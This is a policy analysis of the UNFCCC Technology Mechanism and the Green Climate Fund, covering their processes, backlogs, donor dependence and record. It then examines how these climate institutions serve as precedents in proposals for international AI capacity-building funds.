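# The UNFCCC Technology Mechanism and the Green Climate Fund as precedents for AI capacity building

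## How the UN climate convention's Technology Mechanism works

In 2010, the parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the climate treaty of 1992, set up the Technology Mechanism to help developing countries obtain and use climate technology. It consists of a committee that advises on policy and a centre that gives technical assistance, neither of which hands out large sums of money.

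Developing countries have pressed for technology and finance in environmental treaties for decades, on much the same grounds each time. Industrialised countries produced most of the accumulated pollution, and their firms hold much of the equipment, patents and engineering experience needed to clean it up. A poorer country that agrees to limit its emissions takes on costs for a problem it did little to cause, so it asks for help as a condition of agreeing.

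That deal is in Article 4 of the climate treaty. Under Article 4.5, developed countries must take "all practicable steps" to help other countries, especially developing ones, obtain environmentally sound technologies and know-how, and must pay for this "as appropriate". They must also support developing countries' own ability to create technology. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries meet theirs on finance and technology, as C2ES, a US climate policy think tank, explains in an October 2025 discussion paper. But Article 4.5 sets no amount or deadline, and the words "practicable" and "as appropriate" leave each developed country to judge what it owes.

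A few companies in a few countries control most of the leading AI models and the computing power behind them. Governments that have neither have asked the UN for help in language similar to that used in the climate talks. The Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of September 2024, and the proposed Global Fund for AI have prompted comparisons with the climate institutions.

### The Cancún decision

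The parties tried several times to carry out the promise in Article 4.5 before they set up anything lasting. They agreed a technology transfer framework in Marrakesh in 2001 and a funding programme in Poznan in 2008. In December 2010, at their annual conference (the COP) in Cancún, Mexico, they created the Technology Mechanism and divided the work between two bodies.

The Technology Executive Committee (TEC) is the Technology Mechanism's policy arm. Its 22 experts, from developed and developing countries, study what holds back the spread of climate technology, publish their analysis and make recommendations. The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) is the implementation arm, which helps individual countries when they ask. The centre is a small secretariat, and a network of research institutes, consultancies, companies and non-profit groups carries out most of the work. Neither the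 TEC nor the CTCN can order a government to pay for anything or a company to license a patent.

The Cancún decision also established that countries determine their own technology needs, so the CTCN waits for them to request help. This protects countries from donors pushing their preferred technologies, but it also favours governments that already know what to ask for, which are not always those with the greatest need.

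### From request to result

A city, agency, university or business brings a request to its country's national designated entity (NDE), the office that the government names as its contact for the CTCN, often inside an environment or science ministry. The NDE decides whether to send the request to the centre, whose staff then screen it. Since 2024 the screening criteria have emphasised clear benefits for the requesting country and a fit with its national policies. They have also narrowed the types of request a country can make, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026), an evaluation of the CTCN by the consultants Ernst & Young.

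If the request passes, the centre and the country draw up a response plan that sets out the work and its cost. Network members bid for the job, and the winner delivers the study, training or pilot. The government pays nothing and receives no cash, since the money goes to the contractor. Funding is usually capped at about US$250,000 per request, which is enough for a feasibility study or a small pilot but not for major construction such as a sea wall.

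Follow-up is the weakest step. The CTCN's form for assessing project outcomes after closure was introduced only in April 2024 and piloted in 2025. The consultants found that limited funding, staff turnover and the difficulty of measuring such outcomes have kept it from being fully used. In 2025, the CTCN did give further help to some NDEs that asked for it after a project had ended.

Requests to the CTCN vary widely. In Viet Nam, the port city of Hai Phong is to get a pilot of a localised early-warning system for disasters, which *Update on the implementation of the workplan of the Technology Mechanism Initiative* (Kim and Rudloff, 2025) listed among the CTCN's new projects in September 2025. A Kenyan project shows more of how funding leads to results. In 2024 the European Commission gave the CTCN US$2.1 million, or about US$300,000 per technology, to match seven technologies to the needs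 of poorer countries and small islands. One of them concerned sulphur hexafluoride, a very powerful greenhouse gas that insulates electrical switchgear. By 2026, CTCN (2026) reported, Kenya had a road map for phasing out the gas and a pilot project. The Commission then extended the programme to December 2027, with extra activities to scale up the Kenyan work, but the gas has yet to be phased out.

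### The record in numbers

The CTCN received 536 requests from 117 developing countries between its start and 1 August 2026. Its own count of the requests by status is below.

| Stage on 1 August 2026 | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or did not meet the criteria | 74 | 14% |
| Under review | 83 | 15% |
| In design | 128 | 24% |
| Under way | 81 | 15% |
| Completed | 170 | 32% |

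The table shows a worrying backlog. Some 292 requests were still open, and the CTCN had completed 18 projects in its latest reporting year. According to UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), UNEP, the UN's environment programme and the centre's host, put the normal rate at about 30 a year in its bid to remain host. Clearing the existing requests would take almost ten years at that rate, and about sixteen at 18 a year. Ernst & Young heard of projects that, because of delays, had lost their relevance by the time work began. Even so, the people it surveyed rated the assistance at 3.2 out of 4 for relevance to their countries' needs. Those who gave lower marks complained of small budgets, too few local partners and too much remote work.

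Africa accounts for 54 per cent of the requests that the CTCN has processed, and the least developed countries for 36 per cent. The most common request, at 29 per cent, is for information or tools to support decisions. Another 17 per cent are for feasibility studies, and 14 per cent are for road maps and strategies for particular sectors. Together, these three kinds of preparatory work make up 60 per cent of requests.

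The sums are small. Thirty projects a year at the full US$250,000 each would cost US$7.5 million, excluding the centre's own staff. No country owes the CTCN a fixed annual contribution, and much of its work depends on grants for particular programmes. Since July 2024, the Adaptation Fund, a separate climate fund, has put US$10 million into a programme that should pay for 60 projects over five years. Another programme, which ran from June 2023 to October 2025, received US$3.28 million from the European Commission for ten projects in communities where climate change raises the risk of conflict. This dependence on grants shows in the latest figures, because the CTCN attributes its drop in completed projects to the end of the Commission's programme and the changeover between two phases of the Adaptation Fund's.

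The centre is a unit inside a host organisation and answers to the parties. UNEP has hosted it since 2013. The parties opened the role to competition in January 2026, and 22 organisations applied. An evaluation panel shortlisted UNEP and a joint bid by two other UN bodies, UNIDO (industrial development) and UNOPS (project services). According to UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), the parties' implementation body recommended UNEP in June and asked for a draft memorandum of understanding under which the host would appoint the centre's director and core staff. The parties settled the hosting question at COP 31 in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) ranks this as the most significant of seven technology decisions there. The centre's term now runs to the end of 2041, and the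 first hosting agreement lasts five years and can be renewed twice.

### Advice without delivery

Developing countries have complained for years that the mechanism's work leaves them with little more than reports. Yu (2026) makes this case on behalf of the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, in *Implementing the Belém Technology Implementation Programme*. Yu argues that the mechanism has remained "process-oriented and advisory" and that developed countries have never acted on the scale that Article 4.5 calls for. Yu also objects that the mechanism tracks its performance by counting workshops, publications and projects, which cannot show whether a country ended up with more technology in use or more ability to make its own.

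Some of the mechanism's own reporting supports this. The TEC and CTCN aimed to produce five sets of joint policy recommendations and two joint publications by 2027. According to their *Monitoring and evaluation report on the implementation of joint activities* (2026), they had produced none of these by the end of 2025, although the CTCN had contributed to TEC-led publications.

The mechanism's defenders usually reply that nobody gave it the money or the powers to do more. This reply has considerable merit, and the defenders differ from the critics mainly over whom to blame. Interviewees told Ernst & Young that the parties and the CTCN's Advisory Board keep adding tasks without adding resources. Yu does not really dispute this either, and in the same paper calls the CTCN's funding inadequate and volatile, and asks developed countries to raise it and the host to contribute as a condition of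 hosting.

Limited funding explains why the projects are small and probably explains much of the queue. It is a weaker explanation for the missing joint recommendations, which the two bodies could have drafted at little cost in their existing meetings. It also doesn't explain the lack of follow-on investment. A CTCN project is meant to lead to a larger investment from a body such as the Green Climate Fund, the main climate fund under the UNFCCC, or the older Global Environment Facility. The UNFCCC review found that few such investments had followed, with exceptions such as a Kenya Commercial Bank project. The CTCN's results were hard to fit to the funds' criteria, partly because the funds' priorities kept changing. Within governments, the offices that deal with the CTCN and the Green Climate Fund often worked together too little. These are design faults, so a bigger budget for the CTCN alone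 would produce more studies that face the same obstacles to investment.

### The dispute over intellectual property

Powers matter most where patents are concerned. Intellectual property already divided the parties before Cancún, and negotiators left it out of the 2010 decision.

Developing countries argue that patents and restrictive licences keep new climate technology too expensive for them, especially in its early years. Yu lists remedies that include cheaper licences for poorer countries, fuller use of the exceptions that trade law already allows, and patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together on common terms. Developed countries have generally answered that patents give firms a reason to invent and let them sell in new markets without fear of copying. They would rather leave the subject to the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization,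 and they argue that the cost of borrowing, weak regulation and a lack of skilled staff are larger obstacles.

Who is right depends on the technology and on what the country wants to do with it. A ministry buying standard solar panels in a competitive market has little to gain from a patent pool and will worry more about the interest rate on its loan. A country that wants to manufacture a new product with a single patent owner could gain much more. The CTCN's record cannot settle the argument. Countries ask the CTCN for what it offers, and it has no licences to give, so a shortage of requests about patents would not show whether patents are a barrier.

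### The Belém programme and the 2027 review

The Belém Technology Implementation Programme is the latest attempt to fix the mechanism. In Dubai in 2023, the parties agreed to set up such a programme at the end of the first global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly check on progress. It was meant to address weaknesses that an earlier assessment of the mechanism had identified: limited resources, too little follow-up to CTCN projects and poor support for the NDEs. The parties then spent two years disagreeing about what the programme was for, how long it should last, who should run it and who should pay. C2ES reported that talks in June 2025 ended without a draft text.

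They adopted the programme that November at COP 30 in Belém, Brazil. It has five main elements:

- tackling obstacles at each stage of a technology's development and use;
- strengthening national systems of innovation, meaning the research bodies, firms and rules that let a country develop technology itself;
- building technology priorities into national plans and projects;
- helping countries write project proposals that a funder could accept, and find partners;
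- mobilising financial and non-financial support.

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called the adoption "a clear shift towards better delivery" in UNFCCC's *A new era for climate technology to support developing countries*. He also thanked Austria for an early voluntary contribution towards the secretariat's new tasks. The programme is starting modestly, working largely through the TEC and the CTCN, which have to fit its elements into their existing plans. Its last element sets an aim but does not create a fund. The CTCN has begun to bring Belém themes into its regional forums for NDEs and to help find finance for some finished projects. From 2027, the centre's revised functions will include supporting pilots and project proposals, giving NDEs logistical help and evaluating long-term results.

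The programme offers a possible venue for the patent dispute. The parties will hold a first global dialogue on technology in June 2027, and UNFCCC's *Outcomes of the Belém Climate Change Conference* invited proposals for its topics until 1 July 2026. Yu wants the dialogues to address intellectual property and trade barriers openly, though they cannot change any country's patent law.

A second periodic assessment of the Technology Mechanism is under way and should conclude at COP 32, in Ethiopia, in late 2027. The assessors will have only months of work under the CTCN's revised functions to examine. The joint work programme of the TEC and the CTCN expires in the same year, so the parties will have to plan the next one before they know whether the Belém changes have worked.

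### The mechanism's own work on AI

The mechanism has also worked directly on AI capacity building. It launched its Initiative on Artificial Intelligence for Climate Action in June 2023, and the parties endorsed the work at COP 28 later that year. A workplan for 2024 to 2027 followed. According to CTCN's *Region-tailored Capacity Building Programmes for Artificial Intelligence*, it focuses particularly on the least developed countries and small island states, and covers policy discussion, training and regional networks of organisations that can support AI projects.

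The initiative has mostly delivered knowledge so far. The TEC published a technical paper in July 2025 on the opportunities and risks of AI for climate action, and in October it held a forum, online and in Dar es Salaam, for more than 300 people from over 40 countries. The CTCN trained NDE officials region by region, then turned the sessions into a free video course and sent it to 162 NDEs. A yearly competition drew 634 entries from 110 countries in 2025, and the winner, Alisa Luangrath of Laos, had designed an AI-based system for farming and irrigation. In April 2026 the TEC, the CTCN and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open-source technology, opened the AI Climate Application Hub, a collection of free tools. Ferraz da Silva (2026), who chairs the TEC, describes the hub in *UNFCCC Technology Mechanism Initiative on AI for Climate Action* as a way for developing countries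 to use open-source materials in their own projects.

Recruiting organisations with AI expertise has gone slowly. Kim and Rudloff report in *Update on the Implementation of the Joint Work Programme* that the CTCN invited 23 to join its network in May 2025, and that three had become members by December. They give four examples of projects in individual countries. Two were under way, one in Mali that uses digital energy audits and smart building controls, and one in North Macedonia that improves a wildfire information system. The CTCN was preparing the other two, a pilot that applies AI to losses from the water supply in Tocopilla, Chile, and an AI-based platform for weather and climate data in Tajikistan.

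## How the Green Climate Fund raises and spends money

The CTCN can pay for a study of a sea wall, and a developing country can turn to the Green Climate Fund (GCF) for money to build it. The GCF offers grants, cheap loans, equity and guarantees. By the end of July 2026, the fund had approved US$20.4 billion for 359 projects and programmes in 135 countries and had paid out about a third of that.

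### A board of two halves

The parties agreed in Cancún in 2010 to create the GCF and adopted its founding rules in Durban a year later. It is an "operating entity" of the UNFCCC's Financial Mechanism, the treaty's arrangement for moving money to developing countries. It also serves the Paris Agreement, and the COP gives it guidance every year. But the GCF is a legally independent institution with its own secretariat in Songdo, South Korea, and its board decides which projects to fund. The World Bank manages its money as trustee.

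Developed and developing countries each have 12 of the board's 24 seats, whereas in most development finance institutions the contributing countries dominate decisions. According to Climate Funds Update, a tracking service run by the think tanks ODI Global and Heinrich Böll Stiftung, multilateral climate funds have given developing countries a greater voice. Those countries regard climate finance as something richer countries owe them under the treaty, so they see little reason to let donors control how it is spent.

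According to Climate Funds Update (2026), developing-country board members have had to defend this position, opposing both voting shares based on contributions and earmarking, which lets a donor reserve its money for a favoured purpose. The 2019 contribution rules prohibited earmarking. Other disputes have lasted for years, including how much money should go to adaptation, how much should pass through national bodies and how much private finance the GCF should attract. The board approved its strategic plan for 2020 to 2023 only after that period had begun. Equal seats do not give developing countries a say over how much donors pay in.

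### From pledge to payment

A contribution starts as a pledge, usually at a conference, and is confirmed when the donor signs a contribution agreement. In January 2026, two years into the current funding round, Canada, France and Italy had still not confirmed pledges worth about US$860 million. After signing, a donor has up to nine years to pay, in cash or in promissory notes that the trustee cashes later.

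These schedules limit what the board can approve, because it has to stay within the resources it holds or can count on. In 2022 it ran short and approved only 19 proposals, worth US$1.42 billion in total. It had previously approved more than US$1 billion at a single meeting.

Governments apply for GCF money through an accredited entity, an organisation that the GCF has approved to propose and manage projects. The entity normally sends the secretariat a short concept note and then a full proposal. The GCF acknowledges in its fifteenth report to the COP that partners once waited more than two years for feedback on a concept note.

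The country's national designated authority (NDA), the government office that deals with the GCF, must then confirm in writing that it has no objection. This stops an outside organisation from pushing through a project that the government does not want. It also makes the timetable depend on an office that may lose its staff after an election. The GCF blames changes of government and of NDA for some recent delays to its preparatory grants, and the same offices issue the no-objection letters.

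The secretariat and an independent technical panel each review the proposal, and either can return it to the entity for more work. The proposal then goes to the board, which met three times in 2025, so missing a meeting can delay it by several months.

The GCF releases money for an approved project only after the GCF and the entity have signed a legal agreement and satisfied its conditions. At the end of July 2026, at least 35 approved projects had no agreement in force. The GCF has been working on this backlog. *GCF advances 10 newly approved climate projects towards implementation* (Green Climate Fund, 2026) reports that it signed agreements on 29 October for ten projects that the board had just approved.

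Disbursement is the last step, and the GCF pays out money as work progresses. Some lag is normal for projects that run for years, but the GCF's own targets will widen the gap between approved and disbursed funding. Under its work programme, the GCF aims to approve US$2.7 billion to US$3 billion a year and pay out US$1.07 billion to US$1.19 billion, about 40 per cent as much. The board has asked the secretariat to look for ways to pay faster.

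### A desalination project in Jordan

In October 2025 the GCF's board approved US$295 million for a desalination plant at Aqaba, on Jordan's Red Sea coast, and a pipeline to carry its water to Amman. The Green Climate Fund (2026) puts the cost of the whole project at US$6.664 billion, so the fund's loans and grants cover a little over 4 per cent. According to TerraDaily, the GCF's money is meant to offset risk for larger lenders. The project officially launched in November 2026. The plant should produce 300 million cubic metres of water a year and meet about 40 per cent of the country's municipal demand by 2030.

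Large projects like this contribute to one of the GCF's most quoted figures, the US$60 billion of co-financing that it reports across its portfolio. That figure counts what other investors put into the same projects, but does not show how much they would have invested without the GCF. In the Jordan project, other investors are supplying almost 96 per cent of the money.

A coastal protection project in Tuvalu depended far more directly on the GCF. The fund has paid out its full US$36 million for the project, which has reclaimed 7.3 hectares of land in Funafuti and shielded 60 per cent of the island's people from storm surges and rising seas.

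### Direct access for national bodies

For many years, developing countries could reach climate funds only through UN agencies and development banks. The Adaptation Fund pioneered direct access, in which a national institution that meets the required standards applies for money and manages it itself. The GCF adopted this and extended it to regional bodies and private companies. Kenya's KCB Bank, for example, has a GCF programme for small businesses and farmers that are hard for lenders to reach.

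By July 2026 the GCF had accredited 119 direct access entities and 58 international ones, but direct access entities submitted only 18 of the 49 proposals that the board approved in the year to that month. Their share of the money matters more than their number of proposals, and the GCF has set a modest target for it of 25 per cent of committed funding by the end of 2028. Meeting that target would still leave about three-quarters of the funding passing through other organisations, mainly international ones.

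Accreditation has been an obstacle because an applicant has to prove that it can manage money and protect people and the environment, which is easier for a development bank than for a small ministry. In 2025 the board adopted a simpler system to replace the one that Devex's *GCF board approves record $1.2B in funding and accreditation overhaul* called "often-criticized". The secretariat promises to have applications submitted after January 2026 ready for the board within nine months.

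A newly accredited body still has to prepare a project good enough to fund. The GCF pays for some of this preparation through readiness grants, which strengthen government offices and national institutions and help them plan. It has approved 898 of these grants, worth US$778.5 million, and about 40 per cent of the money has gone to adaptation planning. Each direct access entity can now receive US$1 million to strengthen itself and develop proposals. A separate facility pays for detailed project design, and its 129 approved applications have led to 60 funding proposals.

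The results so far are mixed. The GCF aims to bring 29 new direct access entities to their first approved project between 2024 and 2027, and had done so for 18 by July 2026. In the year to July 2026, it approved only 22 proposals under its new readiness programme, partly because selecting the organisations to deliver the grants took longer than planned.

### Totals and results

The amounts fall considerably between pledge and payment. The first two rows below come from Climate Funds Update and the rest from the GCF's report.

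| Stage | Cumulative total | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, without the cancelled US pledges | US$30.0 billion | December 2025 |
| Paid in as cash or promissory notes | US$23.8 billion | December 2025 |
| Approved for projects | US$20.4 billion | July 2026 |
| Approved, with a project under way | US$18.1 billion | July 2026 |
| Disbursed to projects | US$6.9 billion | July 2026 |

The first two figures use exchange rates fixed at each pledging conference. At actual rates, contributions total about US$20.6 billion, according to the trustee's accounts. Approvals have risen since July. In October, Green Climate Fund's *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026) announced another record year. The new approvals should bring the cumulative total to about US$22 billion.

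Adaptation accounts for 50.5 per cent of approved funding and mitigation for 49.5 per cent. The GCF prefers to measure the balance in grant equivalents, which count only the subsidy in a loan. On that basis adaptation gets 60 per cent, because its projects receive more grants. In nominal terms, about 62 per cent of adaptation money goes to African countries, the least developed countries and small island states, above the GCF's 50 per cent target.

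The Green Climate Fund reports that its projects had cut or avoided 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by the end of 2025, a rise of 54 per cent in a year. The number of projects reporting such reductions rose by the same proportion, from 46 to 71, so the average reduction per project did not change. The GCF also reports that its projects have reached 377 million people, 94 million of them directly and the rest indirectly.

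### Faster reviews, and the case for slow ones

Mafalda Duarte, who has run the GCF since 2023, set out to cut project reviews from two years to nine months. The secretariat has applied the nine-month limit to projects submitted since January 2025. It received 39 full proposals between then and July 2026, and had processed 16 in time. It considers another 22 on track. It says the remaining one is late because of the technical panel's assessment. Feedback on concept notes now takes less than two months on average.

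This is an improvement, but the nine months end when a proposal is ready for the board, before the legal agreement and the first payment. The 22 unfinished proposals could still miss the deadline. The GCF's Independent Evaluation Unit, which called for a "faster, better and smarter" fund in 2019, is reviewing the fund's performance and will report in 2027.

A serious argument for slower approval is that the GCF spends public money through other organisations, often in countries with weak oversight, so a rushed approval can do more harm than a late one. A badly planned dam or plantation, for example, can permanently drive people off their land. Every proposal therefore needs a gender assessment and a check against the GCF's policy on Indigenous Peoples, and a separate unit hears complaints about projects. Early scrutiny can also save money. The GCF spent US$8.9 million preparing 17 projects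 that later dropped out, in some cases because priorities had changed, but this is a small sum compared with the cost of a failed project at full scale.

But this argument justifies only the checks. Leaving a concept note unanswered for two years protects neither taxpayers nor villagers. If the secretariat can now reply in two months without dropping any safeguards, most of the old delay served no purpose. Complicated projects will be a harder test, because a nine-month limit could tempt an entity to cut short its consultation with local people. The GCF also still uses interim environmental and social safeguards, and their long-planned replacement was delayed again in 2025.

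### Dependence on donors

The GCF has no guaranteed income. It asks governments for new pledges every four years, and each government decides what to give. The first round, in 2014, raised pledges of US$10.3 billion. The next two raised about US$10 billion for 2020 to 2023 and US$10.6 billion for 2024 to 2027, so pledges have barely grown and, after inflation, have fallen.

Much of this is due to American elections. The United States pledged US$3 billion in 2014 and had paid US$1 billion when the first Trump administration stopped payments. The Biden administration paid another US$1 billion in 2023 and pledged US$3 billion to the current round. In early 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the outstanding US$4 billion, by which time the United States had paid US$2 billion of the US$6 billion it had pledged.

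On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the UNFCCC. The next day, the U.S. Treasury announced that the country was leaving the GCF and giving up its board seat, effective immediately (*Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund*, 2026). Argus Media reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the GCF a radical organisation whose goals conflict with affordable energy. The Green Climate Fund (2026) noted in its reply that only parties to the UNFCCC can sit on its board.

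Other donors are under pressure as well. *IEU's Foresight Study on Climate Finance* (2025), by the Independent Evaluation Unit, notes that the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom are all cutting aid at once, for the first time in nearly three decades. It attributes the cuts mainly to politics, including spending on security and on refugees at home. Most of the experts it consulted expect public climate finance to stay tight, though a minority think it could grow. By the end of 2025, Britain had paid in US$807 million of the US$2 billion it had promised for the current round, and Germany US$540 million of US$2.16 billion. Payment in instalments is normal, but the remainder must come from shrinking aid budgets.

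Record approvals can hide this weakness. In 2026 the board changed how it calculates the amount it can safely commit, which raised its limit for the current round by more than US$4 billion, though no donor gave more as a result. The GCF can therefore promise more against the money it has or expects, which should speed up approvals but leaves less room for error if a donor fails to pay.

Pledging for 2028 to 2031 will probably peak in late 2027. Duarte wants the GCF to reach US$50 billion in total by 2030. An earlier work programme set a goal of US$17 billion in new pledges, but the latest version omits that figure. Solomon Islands, a small island state of the kind the GCF exists to help, was the first country to pledge, at COP 31, according to the Green Climate Fund (2026).

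### A weak link to the Technology Mechanism

The GCF finances a great deal of technology, but little of that money goes through the UNFCCC's own technology bodies. UNFCCC's *Support for climate technologies provided by the operating entities*, an evaluation prepared for the TEC, reports that about 65 per cent of approved GCF proposals had some relevance to technology. That figure came from a scan for 265 technology-related terms, so it is a generous measure. By March 2022 the GCF had approved US$10.4 million for 30 readiness grants with the CTCN as delivery partner, and about a thousand times as much, US$10 billion, for projects.

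Some of these small grants were useful. In Timor-Leste the CTCN helped extend solar power to remote areas, and it reused one plan for efficient appliances in Lesotho, Malawi and Zambia. The evaluation had little evidence on whether GCF projects themselves had spread technology, because most had barely started and had not been independently assessed. Interviewees described the same poor coordination within governments that Ernst & Young later found, but said it was less of a problem where one ministry housed the national offices for both technology and finance.

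The basic problem is that the GCF funds projects that accredited entities propose, and a CTCN study gives a country no priority. The TEC can only ask for changes, and nearly every request in TEC (2025), a list of proposed guidance for the COP to give the GCF, begins with "invites" or "encourages". The TEC asked the fund to prioritise technologies that countries had already identified in more than 100 national needs assessments. It also asked for regular contact between the two sets of national offices and more support for innovation, including AI applications.

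At its 18th meeting, the GCF's board told the secretariat to draft terms for a call for proposals to support climate technology incubators and accelerators, which help new companies develop and sell their products. The draft was due at the 20th meeting, in 2018. In August 2025 the TEC listed the decision as still pending.

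## How the climate precedents are used in the debate on AI funding

Advocates of international AI funding borrow selectively from the climate institutions. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has proposed an AI version of the Climate Technology Centre and Network. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI, but his main models come from global health. Others cite climate policy mainly as an example of what goes wrong. The official debate is based on the Global Digital Compact, whose promises on money and technology are weaker than those in the climate treaty.

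### What the compact promises

The GDC calls for partnerships that bring developing countries finance, training and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which means that a technology is shared only if its owner agrees. On AI, governments also committed to supporting training programmes, access to open models and data, affordable compute and data sets that reflect local languages.

In *Advancing International Cooperation under the Global Digital Compact* (2025), Danish, a programme officer at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, points out that the compact does not oblige any developed country to transfer technology or build capacity. Article 4.5 of the UNFCCC does impose a legal duty on developed countries, and developing countries' own climate commitments depend on it. Under the compact, developing countries have no comparable commitment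 that they could withhold if support did not come.

Developing countries wanted more from the Global Digital Compact (GDC). In an April 2025 brief for the South Centre, Aishwarya Narayanan lists technology transfer, intellectual property and preferential access to finance among the old North–South disputes that returned in the negotiations. The talks continued until days before the summit that adopted the GDC, and there was still a formal objection to the final draft.

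The inclusion of technology transfer was itself a gain. Correa, Danish and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Digital Compact*, had complained that Guterres's policy brief for the negotiations left it out. They noted that developed countries already have technology transfer duties towards the least developed countries under Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, but described those duties as "underapplied or outright ignored". A firmer clause in the GDC might therefore not have led to much technology transfer either.

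Governments asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI that took account of an earlier proposal for a global fund by his High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. They stressed investment from companies and philanthropy, and could meet this commitment without paying anything themselves. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the commitment, marks its only listed milestone as completed because Guterres has submitted his report.

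Correa and colleagues also feared that Guterres's suggestion, in his brief, to reserve a percentage of development aid for digital projects would take money from health, education and housing. The GDC calls for larger digital allocations within development aid. Their fear looks reasonable now that several of the largest donors are cutting aid at once.

### Who cites the climate institutions

UNCTAD (2025) makes the most direct use of a climate precedent, proposing an AI centre and network modelled on the CTCN as part of a wider case for international cooperation. UNCTAD is concerned that hundreds of millions of people in developing countries have no influence over AI but are exposed to its harms, including those from systems that are trained on skewed data and take no account of local conditions.

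The CTCN model is attractive for AI because a small secretariat could match a health ministry with a university that knows how to test diagnostic software, and the ministry would choose the problem. But an AI centre that copied this structure without a reliable funder would probably end up with the same backlog and lack of follow-on investment.

Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who sat on the advisory body, warned in 2024 that without early action on an AI fund, "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change". *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*, a news article that drew on The Guardian, reported the remark. Hall's comparison is about delay and offers little guidance on how to design the fund.

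Many texts from the Global South make demands similar to those in the climate talks but do not propose a climate institution as the model. Narayanan and Danish, in a May 2026 brief for the South Centre, support the Global Fund for AI and call for technology transfer, training and help with the cost of infrastructure. They mention neither the GCF nor the Technology Mechanism. They make one climate comparison, between the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also report that in January 2026 the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, raised its members' lack of infrastructure, connectivity and skills and asked that governments stay at the centre of the UN's AI talks. The South Centre publishes such papers as their authors' views, not those of its member states.

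The moral argument for climate finance applies less well to AI. It rests partly on responsibility for past emissions, whereas the countries leading in AI have mostly left others out of a benefit, which is a weaker basis for claiming a debt. Correa and colleagues come closer to the climate argument by suggesting that ways to share the revenue AI companies earn from public data be considered. A country whose citizens supplied the data could then ask for a share of that revenue instead of relying on donors' goodwill.

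### Guterres's design for a fund

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and matches each tier to the kinds of funding it can realistically attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | No workable strategy, unreliable power and internet, very little data or expertise | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
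| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government, first pilots | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized computing facilities, some start-ups, a strategy in progress | Development banks, philanthropy, public–private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use in business and public services, stable energy, skilled staff | Development banks, philanthropy, public–private partnerships |
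| 4: AI developers | Ability to train large models | Private equity and debt |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1, because private investors have little reason to fund them. It would aim to give every country a "minimum irreducible" capacity, made up of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national strategy.

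Guterres suggests an initial US$1 billion to US$3 billion, enough to move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. An even split would give each of them US$11 million to US$33 million. Narayanan and Danish cite a cost of at least US$5 million to US$6 million per megawatt to build data centres in Asia and the Pacific, so the lower sum would build about two megawatts and leave nothing for electricity or training.

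Guterres recommends a small amount of local compute with cloud services on top, which would avoid much of this cost. That is sensible for a poor country with an unreliable grid, but the country would have to pay for the cloud services every month. The fund would close once it had met its goals. The government would then need to find the money itself or lose part of its new capacity.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The plan does not specify how many committee seats recipients would get. Developing countries have had to defend their equal share of seats on the GCF's board, so they would be wise to settle this point early.

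Contributions would be voluntary and come mainly from governments and philanthropies. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising US$1 billion would require US$2 trillion of transactions at the top rate and US$10 trillion at the bottom rate. The idea draws partly on the airline ticket charge that has raised more than US$2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Governments that adopt the ticket charge collect it as a tax, but technology companies could stop donating at any time.

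### Borrowing from global health

Guterres presents case studies of two health financing schemes and mentions climate funds only briefly, when discussing coordination. The first is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than US$65 billion since 2002. It releases money as countries meet agreed targets, and national committees that include government and civil society design the programmes. An AI fund could similarly release money as countries reach agreed milestones.

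Paying for results works best where people agree on how to measure success. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, note that AIDS-related deaths fell by 73 per cent between 2002 and 2023 in the countries that the Global Fund supports. AI capacity has no comparable measure. As evidence that training works, Guterres cites a German programme for officials in which 87 per cent of graduates went on to implement national AI strategies within 18 months. Strategies are easy to count, but a country can have one and still make little use of AI. If the fund paid by such milestones, it would draw the same criticism that Yu makes of the Technology Mechanism, which counts workshops and publications.

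The other case is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which gets some of its money early through bonds. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges and passes the proceeds to Gavi straight away. The donors' later payments repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

Guterres thinks similar bonds could pay for data centres. They would address a weakness of the GCF, whose donors can back out of their pledges. But the bonds would depend on the pledges behind them, and donors that insisted on the word "voluntary" in the GDC may not want to bind themselves for 20 years. Computing equipment also ages quickly, so donors could still be paying for chips long after they had gone out of use.

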